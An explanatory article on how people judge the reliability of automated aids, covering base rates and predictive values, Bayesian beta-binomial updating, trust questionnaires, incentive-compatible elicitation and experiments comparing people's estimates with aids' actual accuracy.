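# How people estimate an automated aid's reliability from experience and description

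## What reliability means and what a sound estimate would look like

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a judgement, an alert or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Examples include smoke detectors, spam filters, airport scanners that flag suitcases, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and chatbots that answer questions about tax law. All of them make mistakes, and users eventually form a belief about how often an aid is right. That belief is the aid's perceived reliability, and it influences whether a user follows the aid's next judgement.

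People form a belief about an aid's reliability by watching it succeed and fail or by being told how accurate it is. Psychologists call these routes experience and description. Most of the early research used experience. As Chen (2016) noted, participants typically worked with an aid, such as a warning system whose warnings were valid 75% of the time, and had to learn its reliability as they went. Outside the laboratory, an employer or manufacturer can often just give the operator a number. The two routes can lead to different beliefs. Research on human decision-making has repeatedly found that people choose differently when they read probabilities than when they learn them from outcomes, which is called the description–experience gap. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to phishing warnings.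 The stated accuracy is the figure someone gives the user, and the experienced accuracy is the share of correct judgements among the cases the user has seen the aid handle.

### Belief, trust and reliance

Perceived reliability is a person's belief about how often an aid is right. It is narrower than trust, and both differ from what the person does. The standard treatment of the distinction is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which treats trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will serve one's aims even though the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. The review borrows a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is a belief, and trust is an attitude that grows partly out of it. Reliance is the behaviour of following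 the aid's judgement or leaving a case to it. The opposite is overriding the aid, which means rejecting its judgement and acting on one's own.

People's use of an automated aid may not reflect how reliable they believe it is. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also act on an aid's output when they doubt it. A security officer may believe that an alarm is probably false and still open the bag, because missing a bomb is so much worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. Anyone who inferred from the search that the officer believed the alarm would be wrong.

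Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Their examples of a mismatch include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibration is simpler to calculate for perceived reliability than for trust, which has no natural scale, because perceived and actual reliability can be expressed in the same unit. If a person thinks an aid is right 80% of the time and it is right 90% of the time, the person's estimate is ten percentage points too low.

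Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's judgement tracks differences in capability. Estimates can be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution. For example, someone who guesses 75% for every aid may be about right across many aids but unable to tell a good one from a bad one.

### Several correct answers to one question

Reliability, or accuracy, is the share of an aid's judgements that are correct over a stated set of cases. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying that set. An aid that either sounds an alarm or stays silent is right when it sounds an alarm and a threat is present (a hit) or stays silent and there is no threat (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it sounds an alarm and there is no threat (a false alarm) or stays silent and a threat is present (a miss).

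Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give an example that shows how far apart the resulting figures can lie. An airport officer works with a scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of the bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of the bags that do not. Threats turn up in 1% of bags. Over 10,000 bags, the expected counts are these:

| | Threat in the bag | No threat in the bag | Total |
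|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five different measures come out of the table, and each of them has some claim to the name of reliability.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all bags | 95% |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ all bags with a threat | 95% |
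| Correct-rejection rate | correct rejections ÷ all bags without a threat | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | hits ÷ all alarms | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | correct rejections ÷ all silences | 99.9% |

The hit rate and the correct-rejection rate are calculated by dividing by a column total, and give the proportion of dangerous or harmless bags that the scanner classified correctly. The predictive values are calculated by dividing by a row total, and give the proportion of alarms or clearances that were correct. An officer who hears an alarm needs a predictive value, because the officer knows how the scanner responded but not whether the bag is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the predictive values from the scanner's hit and correct-rejection rates and the proportion of bags that are dangerous. The probability of a threat given an alarm is 0.95 × 0.01, divided by the sum of 0.95 × 0.01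 and 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.16. The scanner is wrong about only one harmless bag in twenty, but there are 99 harmless bags for every dangerous one, so false alarms far outnumber hits.

The predictive value therefore depends as much on how common the target is as on how good the scanner is. The same machine's alarms would be right 68% of the time if 10% of bags contained threats, 95% of the time if half did, and less than 2% of the time if one in a thousand did. A tester who puts threats in half the test bags will find that nearly every alarm is genuine, while an airport officer using the same machine at the same settings will find that most alarms are false.

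Overall accuracy can also mislead. A broken scanner that never sounds an alarm would catch nothing, yet it would be right about 99% of these bags, four percentage points more than the working scanner.

Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes the same split as a quarrel between developers and operators. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, and is written for managers who buy detection systems for the defence and homeland security departments. Developers want to know what share of real threats set off an alarm, while operators want to know what share of alarms are caused by real threats. In Cazares's invented example, an air-cargo scanner raises an alarm for 90 of 100 dangerous items and 500 of 10,000 harmless ones. The developers therefore consider it excellent, while the operators find that its alarms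 are right 15% of the time.

Cazares then sends every item that caused an alarm through a second, more expensive scanner. Of the 590 items that reach it, 90 are dangerous. It sounds an alarm for 88 of those and for 25 of the 500 harmless ones, so its alarms are right 78% of the time. Although Cazares describes the second scanner as having the lower false-alarm rate, the counts give 5% for both machines, and its hit rate is only somewhat better. Nearly all of the jump from 15% to 78% comes from the higher share of dangerous items, which is about one in seven at the second scanner and one in a hundred at the first. Two operators, one at each machine, could therefore hold very different but correct beliefs about how often an alarm is right, even though their detectors are almost identical.

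Even when targets are rare, most of an aid's alerts can be correct if its false-alarm rate is close to zero. In 2026 police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of cameras that compared passing faces with a list of wanted or monitored people. According to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have meant some 69,000 wrong alerts. The police put the error at 0.00065%, which is 9 divided by all the faces scanned. But an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which is 9 out of 292, or about 3%. That is several thousand times the published error rate, though it still means that roughly 97% of alerts were right, which is very good.

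Neither percentage covers the people on the list who walked past unrecognised. The police deleted the data whenever the system found no match, so nobody can count these misses, and the trial's hit rate is unknown. The force also set what it calls a conservative threshold for a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a hit rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

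The question "how reliable is it?" therefore has no single right answer for an aid of this kind. An experimenter who compares the reply with the aid's overall accuracy may mark a participant wrong for correctly reporting how often the alarms were genuine.

### A benchmark for learning from cases

Once the measure and the set of cases are settled, a person needs a rule for estimating reliability from a run of successes and failures. The observed share of correct judgements, which is 90% for 18 out of 20, is an obvious estimate but works poorly for short records. After a single correct judgement it is 100%, which no sensible person would believe. Statisticians have a better rule, the beta-binomial model, which provides a standard for judging people's estimates.

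In the model, the aid's reliability is a fixed but unknown number between 0 and 1, and the person's belief about it is a probability distribution over that range. A beta distribution is convenient for this. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, behave like counts of correct and incorrect judgements, and its mean is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The calculation then takes three steps.

1. Choose a starting belief, or prior. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 the distribution is flat: every level of reliability is equally plausible, and the mean is 0.5.
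2. Add 1 to *a* for each correct judgement and 1 to *b* for each incorrect one. After 18 correct and 2 incorrect, *a* = 19 and *b* = 3.
3. Take the mean of the result. In this case it is 19 ÷ 22, or 0.864.

The estimate lies below the observed 0.90 because it is always a weighted average of the observed share and the prior mean, which here is 0.5. The flat prior counts as two cases and the record as twenty, so the prior mean gets a weight of 2/22 and the observed share gets 20/22. With 180 correct out of 200, the same prior would lower the estimate only to 0.896. Reporting slightly less than the observed share after a short run of good performance is therefore correct by this benchmark.

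The spread of the distribution is as informative as its mean. After an aid gets 18 of 20 cases right, the central 95% of the probability runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, and there is roughly an 18% chance that the aid's true reliability is below 0.80. An aid that is right only 75% of the time will get at least 18 of 20 cases right in about one run in eleven, and an aid that is right 95% of the time will get 18 or fewer right in about one run in four. Twenty cases are therefore too few to separate a mediocre aid from an excellent one, though many people would be willing to judge an aid on fewer. After 180 correct cases out of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.93.

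The flat prior is only one possible choice. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed setting both parameters to 0.5 instead. The lecture notes *Bayes I* give one rationale, which is that this choice gives equivalent results whether the unknown quantity is measured as a proportion or on the log-odds scale. It changes the estimate after 18 out of 20 only slightly, to 0.881. Priors that carry real information have a much larger effect. Suppose a user has heard that the aid is 95% accurate and gives that claim as much weight as twenty observed cases (*a* = 19, *b* = 1). After the same record, this user's estimate should be 0.925, which is above the observed share. A sceptic who starts at 0.5 and gives that belief the same weight should end at 0.70. Both have reasoned correctly from the same twenty cases. An estimate that differs from the observed share is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning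 unless one knows what the person believed beforehand, so the benchmark is usually more useful for judging how a belief should change than what its final value should be.

When an aid is usually right, the benchmark rule moves the estimate further after an error than after a success. At an estimate of 0.864, resting on the equivalent of 22 cases, one further success raises the mean to 0.870 and one further error lowers it to 0.826, a change about six times as large. The rule gives errors no extra weight, since each case adds one to one of the counts. The error moves the estimate more because it differs more from what the person already expected. A user whose estimate falls further after an error than it rises after a success may therefore be updating just as the benchmark prescribes. Users overweight errors, in the strict sense, only when their estimate falls further than it would under the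 benchmark.

How far a person's estimate should fall after an error depends on how firmly they held the earlier belief. Some researchers have suggested that people start with a perfect automation schema, a prior belief that machines are nearly always right, so any error comes as a shock. In the beta-binomial model, a high expectation leads to a large drop only if it is weakly held. A person who expects 99% accuracy, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 100 cases, should drop only to 98% after an error on the first trial. If the same expectation carries the weight of only two cases, the estimate should fall to 66%.

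Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted this method to describe how trust in a robot changes over time. In their version, a success adds one amount to *a* and a failure adds a different amount to *b*, and the model estimates both amounts separately for each person. The mean settles on the robot's true reliability only when the two amounts are equal. In one illustration, a failure has a weight of 50 and a success a weight of 20. For a person working with a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, the mean would then approach 0.78, and more experience would not correct it. That may be a fair description of trust, which has no correct value, but it would be a permanent error in an estimate of reliability. The benchmark avoids this error by counting every case once.

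### What the benchmark takes for granted

The plain count assumes, first, that the aid's reliability is constant, as Guo and Yang also assume for their robot. But a real aid's reliability can change when a camera gets dirty, the weather turns, a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, or fraudsters learn what a filter looks for. The old cases then no longer reflect how reliable the aid is now, and a person who averages all of them will be slow to notice the change. Some learning rules give recent cases more weight for this reason. Such a rule can be more accurate than the plain count when reliability changes, but it discards useful information when the aid stays the same.

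The model also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and that each one is as good a guide as any other to the cases the person cares about. Eighteen successes followed by two errors then count the same as two errors followed by eighteen successes. The assumption fails when cases differ in difficulty and the mix shifts, as when a doctor tries a diagnostic program on textbook cases and then uses it in a clinic full of ambiguous ones. It also fails, less noticeably, when the cases are too similar. Twenty questions on one topic may test little more than a single piece of a chatbot's knowledge, and the interval from 0.70 to 0.97 would then be much too narrow for its answers in general.

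Lumping alarms and silences together raises the same problem. An officer who watches the airport scanner handle 20 bags should expect about one alarm, and there is a better than four in five chance that none of the bags contains a threat. In that case, a record of 19 correct out of 20 consists almost entirely of harmless bags passing in silence. The remedy is to keep separate counts of alarms and silences and update a belief about each. But experience accumulates slowly when threats are rare. The officer would have to see about 340 bags to collect 20 alarms, and about 2,000 to collect 20 threats.

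Finally, the person has to see the outcomes. Each step of the updating rule requires knowing whether the aid was right. In experiments, the researcher usually provides this feedback after every case, but at work it may arrive late or not at all. Guo and Yang imagine an elderly person whose household robot announces a medical appointment. The doctor has moved the appointment, but the robot's calendar is out of date, and the owner discovers the mistake only on arriving at the surgery. If the owner had stayed at home that day for some other reason, they might never have learned of the error. Cazares also points out that operators do not know in advance which items hold a real threat. Where officers open only the bags that set off an alarm, they learn about hits and false alarms but almost nothing about misses. They can use these outcomes to estimate how often an alarm is right. If they used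 the same figure as an estimate of overall accuracy, however, they would get 16% for a scanner that is right about 95% of the bags, and checking more bags in the same way would not correct the error.

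## Measuring perceived reliability: ratings, numeric estimates and behaviour

Researchers measure how reliable a person believes an aid to be by asking them to rate it, asking for a numeric estimate of its reliability, or observing whether they follow its judgements. These methods can give different results for the same person, and only the numeric estimate can be checked for accuracy against the benchmark.

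Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems in 2000. Madsen and Gregor published another in the same year, and Körber's followed in 2019. Muir's questions, from 1989, concern automatic controllers, while Ross (2008) and Schaefer (2013) wrote theirs for doctoral dissertations on decision aids and robots. Most of the wordings appear in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, and Körber's in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), part of a catalogue of questionnaires hosted by George Mason University. Typical examples are these:

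| Questionnaire | Statement or question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | "The system is reliable" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Muir | "To what extent can you count on the system to do its job?" | 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely) |
| Madsen and Gregor | "The system performs reliably" | Degree of agreement |
| Körber | "The system might make sporadic errors" | Degree of agreement |
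| Ross | "How often did you notice an error made by Teammate A?" | 1 (not at all) to 9 (many times) |
| Ross | "What percentage of responses by Teammate A do you think were correct?" | 0% to 100% |
| Schaefer | "What % of the time will this robot" be reliable? | 0% to 100%, in steps of ten |

### Ratings

Ratings distinguish well between better and worse aids. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people short videos of chatbots and self-driving cars and had them complete the Jian questionnaire after each. A chatbot that correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, averaged 4.57 out of 7 on the seven statements that express trust. A chatbot that got such questions wrong, for example by answering that 50 is bigger than 5,000, averaged 2.00.

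We cannot tell whether 4.57 is too low for a chatbot that answered correctly, because the questionnaire does not define the score such a chatbot deserves. A viewer who had seen it answer only easy questions would also have good reason to rate it cautiously. People use rating scales differently, too, so one person's 5 may express the same belief as another's 6.

Some of the statements have little to do with accuracy. "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system" both count towards the trust score. Someone who had never used a chatbot could therefore give it a lower score than a regular user would, even if both thought it was right equally often.

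The questionnaire has other weaknesses. According to the HRI Scale Database, Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found evidence that the original version skews answers towards the positive end. Five of the twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive", express distrust. Some researchers score the questionnaire by reversing the answers to those five and averaging all twelve, but Scharowski and colleagues found that a single scale fitted their data poorly, and recommend separate scores for trust and distrust.

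Subscales on reliability or competence come closer to measuring how reliable people think an aid is. Madsen and Gregor's subscale for perceived reliability has five statements, but two of them are about consistency, including "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times". That would be true even of a spam filter that wrongly deleted every invoice. Körber's questionnaire has statements nearer to accuracy, such as "The system is capable of interpreting situations correctly". Even these can be hard to interpret. Every real aid "might make sporadic errors", so a person who fully agrees with that statement may have in mind an error every hour or every year.

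Answers to a plainly worded statement about reliability may also reflect general approval of the aid. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reduces the Jian questionnaire to three statements, for studies that need to ask the same people repeatedly. Respondents rate how far they are confident in the aid, find it reliable and can trust it. Among people who read about an AI assistant that performed either well or badly, the answers had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between pairs of statements. Part of this correlation comes from pooling the two groups, but it still suggests that few respondents thought the assistant reliable without trusting it, or the reverse. Researchers who want to measure perceived reliability separately from trust will need a different kind of question.

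### Numeric estimates

A researcher can compare a participant's percentage with the truth if the question makes clear what it is a percentage of. Ross asks about responses the aid has already given, so if the aid got 18 out of 20 right, the correct answer is 90%. Other researchers ask for the probability that the aid's next judgement will be right. For a person who began with a flat prior, the benchmark answer is then 86.4%. A participant who replied "86%" would be underestimating the aid on Ross's question but would be almost exactly right on the other.

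A question can also ask about only one type of judgement the aid makes. Wang and colleagues (2009) studied a simulated combat aid that used lights to identify people. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reports that their participants rated the statement "I can trust that blue lights indicate soldiers" and a matching one about red lights and terrorists. A researcher could instead ask for a percentage for each light, to measure beliefs about the two predictive values separately.

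Researchers can also ask people how many errors they remember. Converting that count into a reliability figure requires the number of cases, since four errors mean 80% accuracy over 20 cases and 98% over 200. People can count only the errors they noticed, so a low count may mean that someone thinks highly of the aid or that they may not have been paying attention.

Ratings on a percentage scale are not always estimates of reliability. Schaefer asks respondents what percentage of the time a robot will "have errors", which a researcher could check against a log, but also what percentage of the time it will "be friendly". The scale also moves in steps of ten percentage points, so respondents cannot give the correct figure for a robot that is right 95% of the time.

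People often round their estimates even when the scale allows more exact answers, and this can make them seem to give errors too much weight. For the user with 18 successes in 20 cases, the estimate should move from 86.4% to 87.0% after another success or to 82.6% after another error. If the user rounds to the nearest ten, the researcher sees 90% at the start, 90% after the success and 80% after the error. A justified drop of about four points looks like a drop of ten, and the success seems to have had no effect. Averaging over many people whose estimates start at different points removes most of this distortion, but the distortion can badly mislead anyone who studies a single person's answers.

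On-screen sliders cause a different problem, because the handle's starting position can influence the answer. If the handle starts at 50% and people move it only nine-tenths of the way to the figure they have in mind, someone who means 90% will report 86%, and someone who means 60% will report 59%. People will then seem to underrate good aids and to see less difference between aids than they really do. Starting the handle at the person's previous answer removes the pull towards 50%, but small changes of belief may go unreported because leaving the handle in place takes no effort. An empty box for typing a number avoids both problems, though it probably encourages round numbers.

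The upper limit of the scale matters more in studies of highly reliable aids. If an aid is right 95% of the time, people can overestimate its reliability by at most 5 percentage points but underestimate it by up to 95. Misreadings and careless answers therefore lower the average estimate instead of cancelling out.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) describe an experiment from early 2023 in which 160 people in the United States judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with the help of a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers based the system's decisions on those of a real algorithm and added errors so that it judged 38 of the 40 pairs correctly. They told participants that the system was 95% accurate, showed them three examples, and then asked them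 to estimate its accuracy.

The average estimate was 88%, below the true figure of 95%, but the median was exactly 95% and the answers ranged from 19% to 98%. The average alone doesn't show whether the group as a whole slightly underrated the system or most people were right and a few answered far too low. For example, if 80 out of 100 people answered 95% and the other 20 answered 60%, the average would be 88% and the median 95%. Some of the low answers may have been sincere, since the system got one of the three examples wrong.

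### Paying for honest numbers

People may take more care if accuracy earns them money, but the payment scheme has to make an honest report the one that earns the most on average. One obvious scheme rewards exaggeration instead. Suppose a participant reports the probability that the aid's next judgement will be right, and receives that percentage of $10 if it is right and the rest of the $10 if it is wrong. A report of 80% then earns $8 or $2. A participant who believes the probability is 80% can expect 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $2 = $6.80 for reporting 80%, but 0.8 × $10 = $8 for reporting 100%.

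The quadratic scoring rule, which weather forecasters know as the Brier score, solves this by penalising large misses disproportionately. It scores the outcome as 1 if the aid is right and 0 if it is wrong. The participant starts with $10 and loses $10 times the square of the gap between the report and the outcome. For someone who believes 80%, the payments work out as follows:

| Report | Payment if the aid is right | Payment if the aid is wrong | Expected payment |
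|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |

The honest report always has the highest expected payment, but the advantage is small. Saying 90% instead of 80% costs this participant ten cents on average. The rule also assumes that people care only about their average winnings. A cautious person may give a number closer to 50%, because a report of exactly 50% guarantees $7.50 whatever the aid does.

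A lottery can stop participants' caution about risk from distorting their reports. The participant reports the probability that the aid's next judgement will be right, and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than the report, the participant gets that percentage chance of winning $10. Otherwise, the participant wins the $10 if the aid's judgement is right. Suppose someone who believes the probability is 80% reports 90%, and the computer draws 85. They must then bet on the aid, which they believe gives them an 80% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given them an 85% chance. Reporting 70% is also a mistake, because a draw of 75 would replace the 80% chance with a 75% one. Since there is only one prize, honesty gives participants the best chance of winning it, however they feel about risk. But the procedure is hard to explain, and participants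 who do not understand it may see no reason to be honest.

If the question is about the aid's overall accuracy, the experimenter knows the answer and can pay people for getting close. The best answer still depends on the payment rule. Consider again a person with a flat prior who has seen the aid succeed in 18 of 20 cases. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best answer is about 86%, the mean of the person's belief. If it grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is the median, about 87.5%. If there is a bonus only for landing within one point of the truth, the best answer is close to the peak of the belief, at 90%. A gap of a few points between two paid studies may therefore come from the payment rule.

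### Behaviour

Researchers also infer beliefs from what people do with an aid. The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the aid's, but agreement can be high even when the aid has no influence. In the face-matching experiment, participants working alone were right about 82% of pairs, and the system was right about 95%. If the participants' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, a participant who ignored the system would agree with it 79% of the time, mostly because both were right.

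Switching gives a better indication of influence. The researcher collects a person's answer, shows them the aid's judgement and lets them answer again. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) applied this method to machine-learning classifiers that labelled tweets as offensive or inoffensive. The classifiers were right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again while seeing one classifier's labels. As a sign of trust, the researchers counted how often people changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one. These counts did not match scores on Körber's questionnaire.

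Neither measure isolated perceived reliability. People using the most accurate classifier had only one chance to follow a wrong classification, so each person's behavioural score depended on a single tweet. The questionnaire score averaged responses to all 19 statements, including "The developers are trustworthy" and "I have already used similar systems". The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about whether people acted on their beliefs about accuracy.

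Whether people choose an aid, or pay for it, depends partly on how well they expect to do without it. Suppose a task pays $1 for each correct answer, and two people agree that an aid is right 90% of the time. One who expects to get 80% right alone should be willing to pay up to ten cents a case to copy the aid's answers, while one who expects to get 90% right alone should pay nothing. The stakes also matter. A security officer who doubts an alarm may still open the bag because missing a real threat could do serious harm.

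Even a free choice between helpers can shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Carragher and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer help from a computer or another person if they repeated the task. About 79% of the 160 participants chose the computer. In an earlier sample, only 50 of 101 did, although their system was slightly more accurate, at 97.6%. The researchers suggest that the example decisions, which only the later group saw, may have impressed people, or that attitudes to AI may have changed between 2021 and 2023. Another difference is that the earlier group answered after using the system.

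The same experiment shows that the methods can agree only weakly. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with their trust in it, rated from 0 to 10, but only 0.28 with their own accuracy when they had its help. Squaring these correlations gives a rough measure of shared variation, 37% for trust and 8% for participants' accuracy. The correlation with trust may be inflated because both answers came from one questionnaire, and a generous mood could raise both.

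The second figure is low partly because accuracy with the system is a poor measure of reliance. Of the 37 participants who scored exactly 95% with the system's help, eight had accepted every decision it made, while another eight had corrected both of its errors and overruled it on two pairs where it was right. Skill also mattered, as accuracy with the system correlated more strongly with accuracy without it (0.37) than with belief. People who said they trusted the system improved more overall than those who did not, but they did worse on the two pairs it got wrong, judging an average of 1.06 correctly compared with 1.33.

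Participants' behaviour also did not match their accuracy estimates. On average, they estimated that the system was 88% accurate and that they were 64% accurate on their own. Anyone who believed this and could not tell which of the system's decisions were wrong should have copied it every time, but only eight of the 160 participants did. Participants expected to reach 81.5% accuracy with the system's help and reached 91.3%, still short of the 95% they would have achieved by copying it. A researcher who inferred their beliefs from how often they overruled the system would have concluded that they thought it was less accurate than they said.

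In busier settings, the demands of the work may have more influence than the aid's reliability. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators do four simulated tasks at once (monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources). Automation could take over any of them. There were four five-minute trials, two with a target automation reliability of 90% and two with 70%. The computer recorded when the automation was on, and the aviators completed the Jian questionnaire after each trial.

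Use of the automation did not differ significantly between the two levels of reliability, and the ratings did not predict use either. The type of task did predict use. Aviators switched the automation on without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when they reported a heavier workload.

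This is only weak evidence that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a study this size could easily miss one of 0.28, the figure from the face-matching experiment. The aviators may also have had trouble seeing how reliable the automation was, because the researchers varied its reliability by adjusting response times and performance limits. The researchers did not ask the aviators how often they thought the automation was right. The aviators may not have noticed that one version was worse, or they may have noticed and used it anyway because they were busy. A numeric estimate after each trial would have helped tell these explanations apart.

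## Experiments comparing people's estimates with the aid's actual accuracy

The most direct test of people's judgement is to fix an aid's accuracy in advance, have people work with it for a block of cases, and then ask how often it was right. Researchers usually use simulated aids so that they can control how many errors the aid makes. Some experiments show that people underestimate good aids, which is the common summary of the results. Other experiments that seem to support this summary measured choices instead of estimates, and a 2024 experiment found that people greatly overestimated poor aids.

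### Evidence that people underestimate good aids

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, state that people often underestimate imperfect automation, and cite a 2001 experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang. Participants used a simulated aid to judge whether system failures were genuine. In the first half, the aid was right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. In the second half, it was right 80% of the time for everyone. Participants noticed the differences between aids and the change halfway through, but their estimates of the aid's accuracy tended to be too low. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the error.

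Because the aid's accuracy changed halfway through, an estimate can also be compared with either its overall accuracy or its current accuracy. An aid that drops from 100% to 80% has been 90% accurate overall by the end, but its current accuracy is 80%. Someone who estimates 85% is underestimating the first figure and overestimating the second. The two figures are the same only for the group whose aid stayed at 80% throughout, so only that group's estimates can be compared with a single figure.

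Zhang and colleagues summarise an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that used a simulated warehouse task. The automation was right 75% of the time. The researchers told one group this figure, but the group still estimated the automation's reliability at less than 75%. A misleading description can't explain this underestimate, since the description matched what the group experienced.

The best-known experiments on people's reluctance to use a good aid involved pictures of camouflaged soldiers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The students said whether they had seen a soldier and rated their confidence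 before seeing the output of a "contrast detector", an automated aid that reported whether a soldier was present.

After the last slide, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. Every student then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had just learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. The report also describes a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, in which 67% of students ignored the aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

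Suppose a student in that position had made 40 errors in 200 trials and the aid had made 20. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The student could expect about eight correct decisions out of ten alone and nine with the aid, so relying on themselves would cost about 50 cents. Someone who would rather be paid for their own work might accept that small loss, so the choice may reflect pride more than beliefs about accuracy.

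The group's 2002 journal article reports three similar experiments with nearly 275 students and also finds a bias towards relying on oneself. But these choices do not show that students underestimated the aid. Most of those who received the error counts turned the aid down even though they knew how accurate it had been, so correcting their estimates was not enough to change their decisions. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of participants explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves, which might mean that they doubted its accuracy or only that they felt more comfortable with their own judgement.

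The students' behaviour also depended on when they saw the aid's verdict. In a related experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the verdict before they answered, and told them that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students were then wrong on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13% of the slides where it was right. The researchers concluded that students relied on the aid too much when they saw its verdict before answering and too little when they saw it afterwards. Seeing the verdict earlier does not make the aid more accurate, so a change in perceived reliability is unlikely to explain the reversal.

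### An experiment in which people overestimated poor aids

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people directly how many of an AI adviser's answers were right. The researchers gave GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, 132 transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 74 transcripts, or 56%, while random guessing would give 33%.

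The researchers then assembled three "advisers" by choosing five transcripts for each. GPT-4 had guessed correctly on one of the low-quality adviser's transcripts, two of the medium-quality adviser's and three of the high-quality adviser's. Participants, all living in the United States, read one set of five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw the AI's guesses and could switch to them.

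In the main experiment, 274 people received no information about the adviser's accuracy. At the end they estimated how many of its five guesses were correct, still without knowing the right answers. A further 181 people answered the same question before they saw any of the AI's guesses, and could earn $1.50 for getting the number exactly right. The average estimates were these:

| Adviser | Actually correct | Estimate before seeing its guesses | Estimate after seeing its guesses |
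|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3.3 (66%) | 2.7 (54%) |
| Medium quality | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3.2 (64%) | 2.8 (56%) |
| High quality | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3.0 (61%) | 2.9 (58%) |

People who had seen the guesses overestimated the low-quality adviser's accuracy by 34 percentage points and the medium-quality adviser's by 16. They were almost exactly right about the high-quality adviser, but only because they expected about three correct answers out of five whichever adviser they had, and the high-quality one happened to get that many. The high-quality adviser was actually 40 points more accurate than the low-quality one, but people's average estimate for it was less than four points higher.

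People may have learned a little from the guesses. Estimates of the low-quality adviser were about 12 points lower among people who had seen its guesses, perhaps because some of them looked implausible. For the high-quality adviser, the difference was three points. But only about 60 people per adviser answered before seeing the guesses, and they were also paid differently, so the pattern may be due to chance or to the payment. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference between answers given before and after seeing the guesses.

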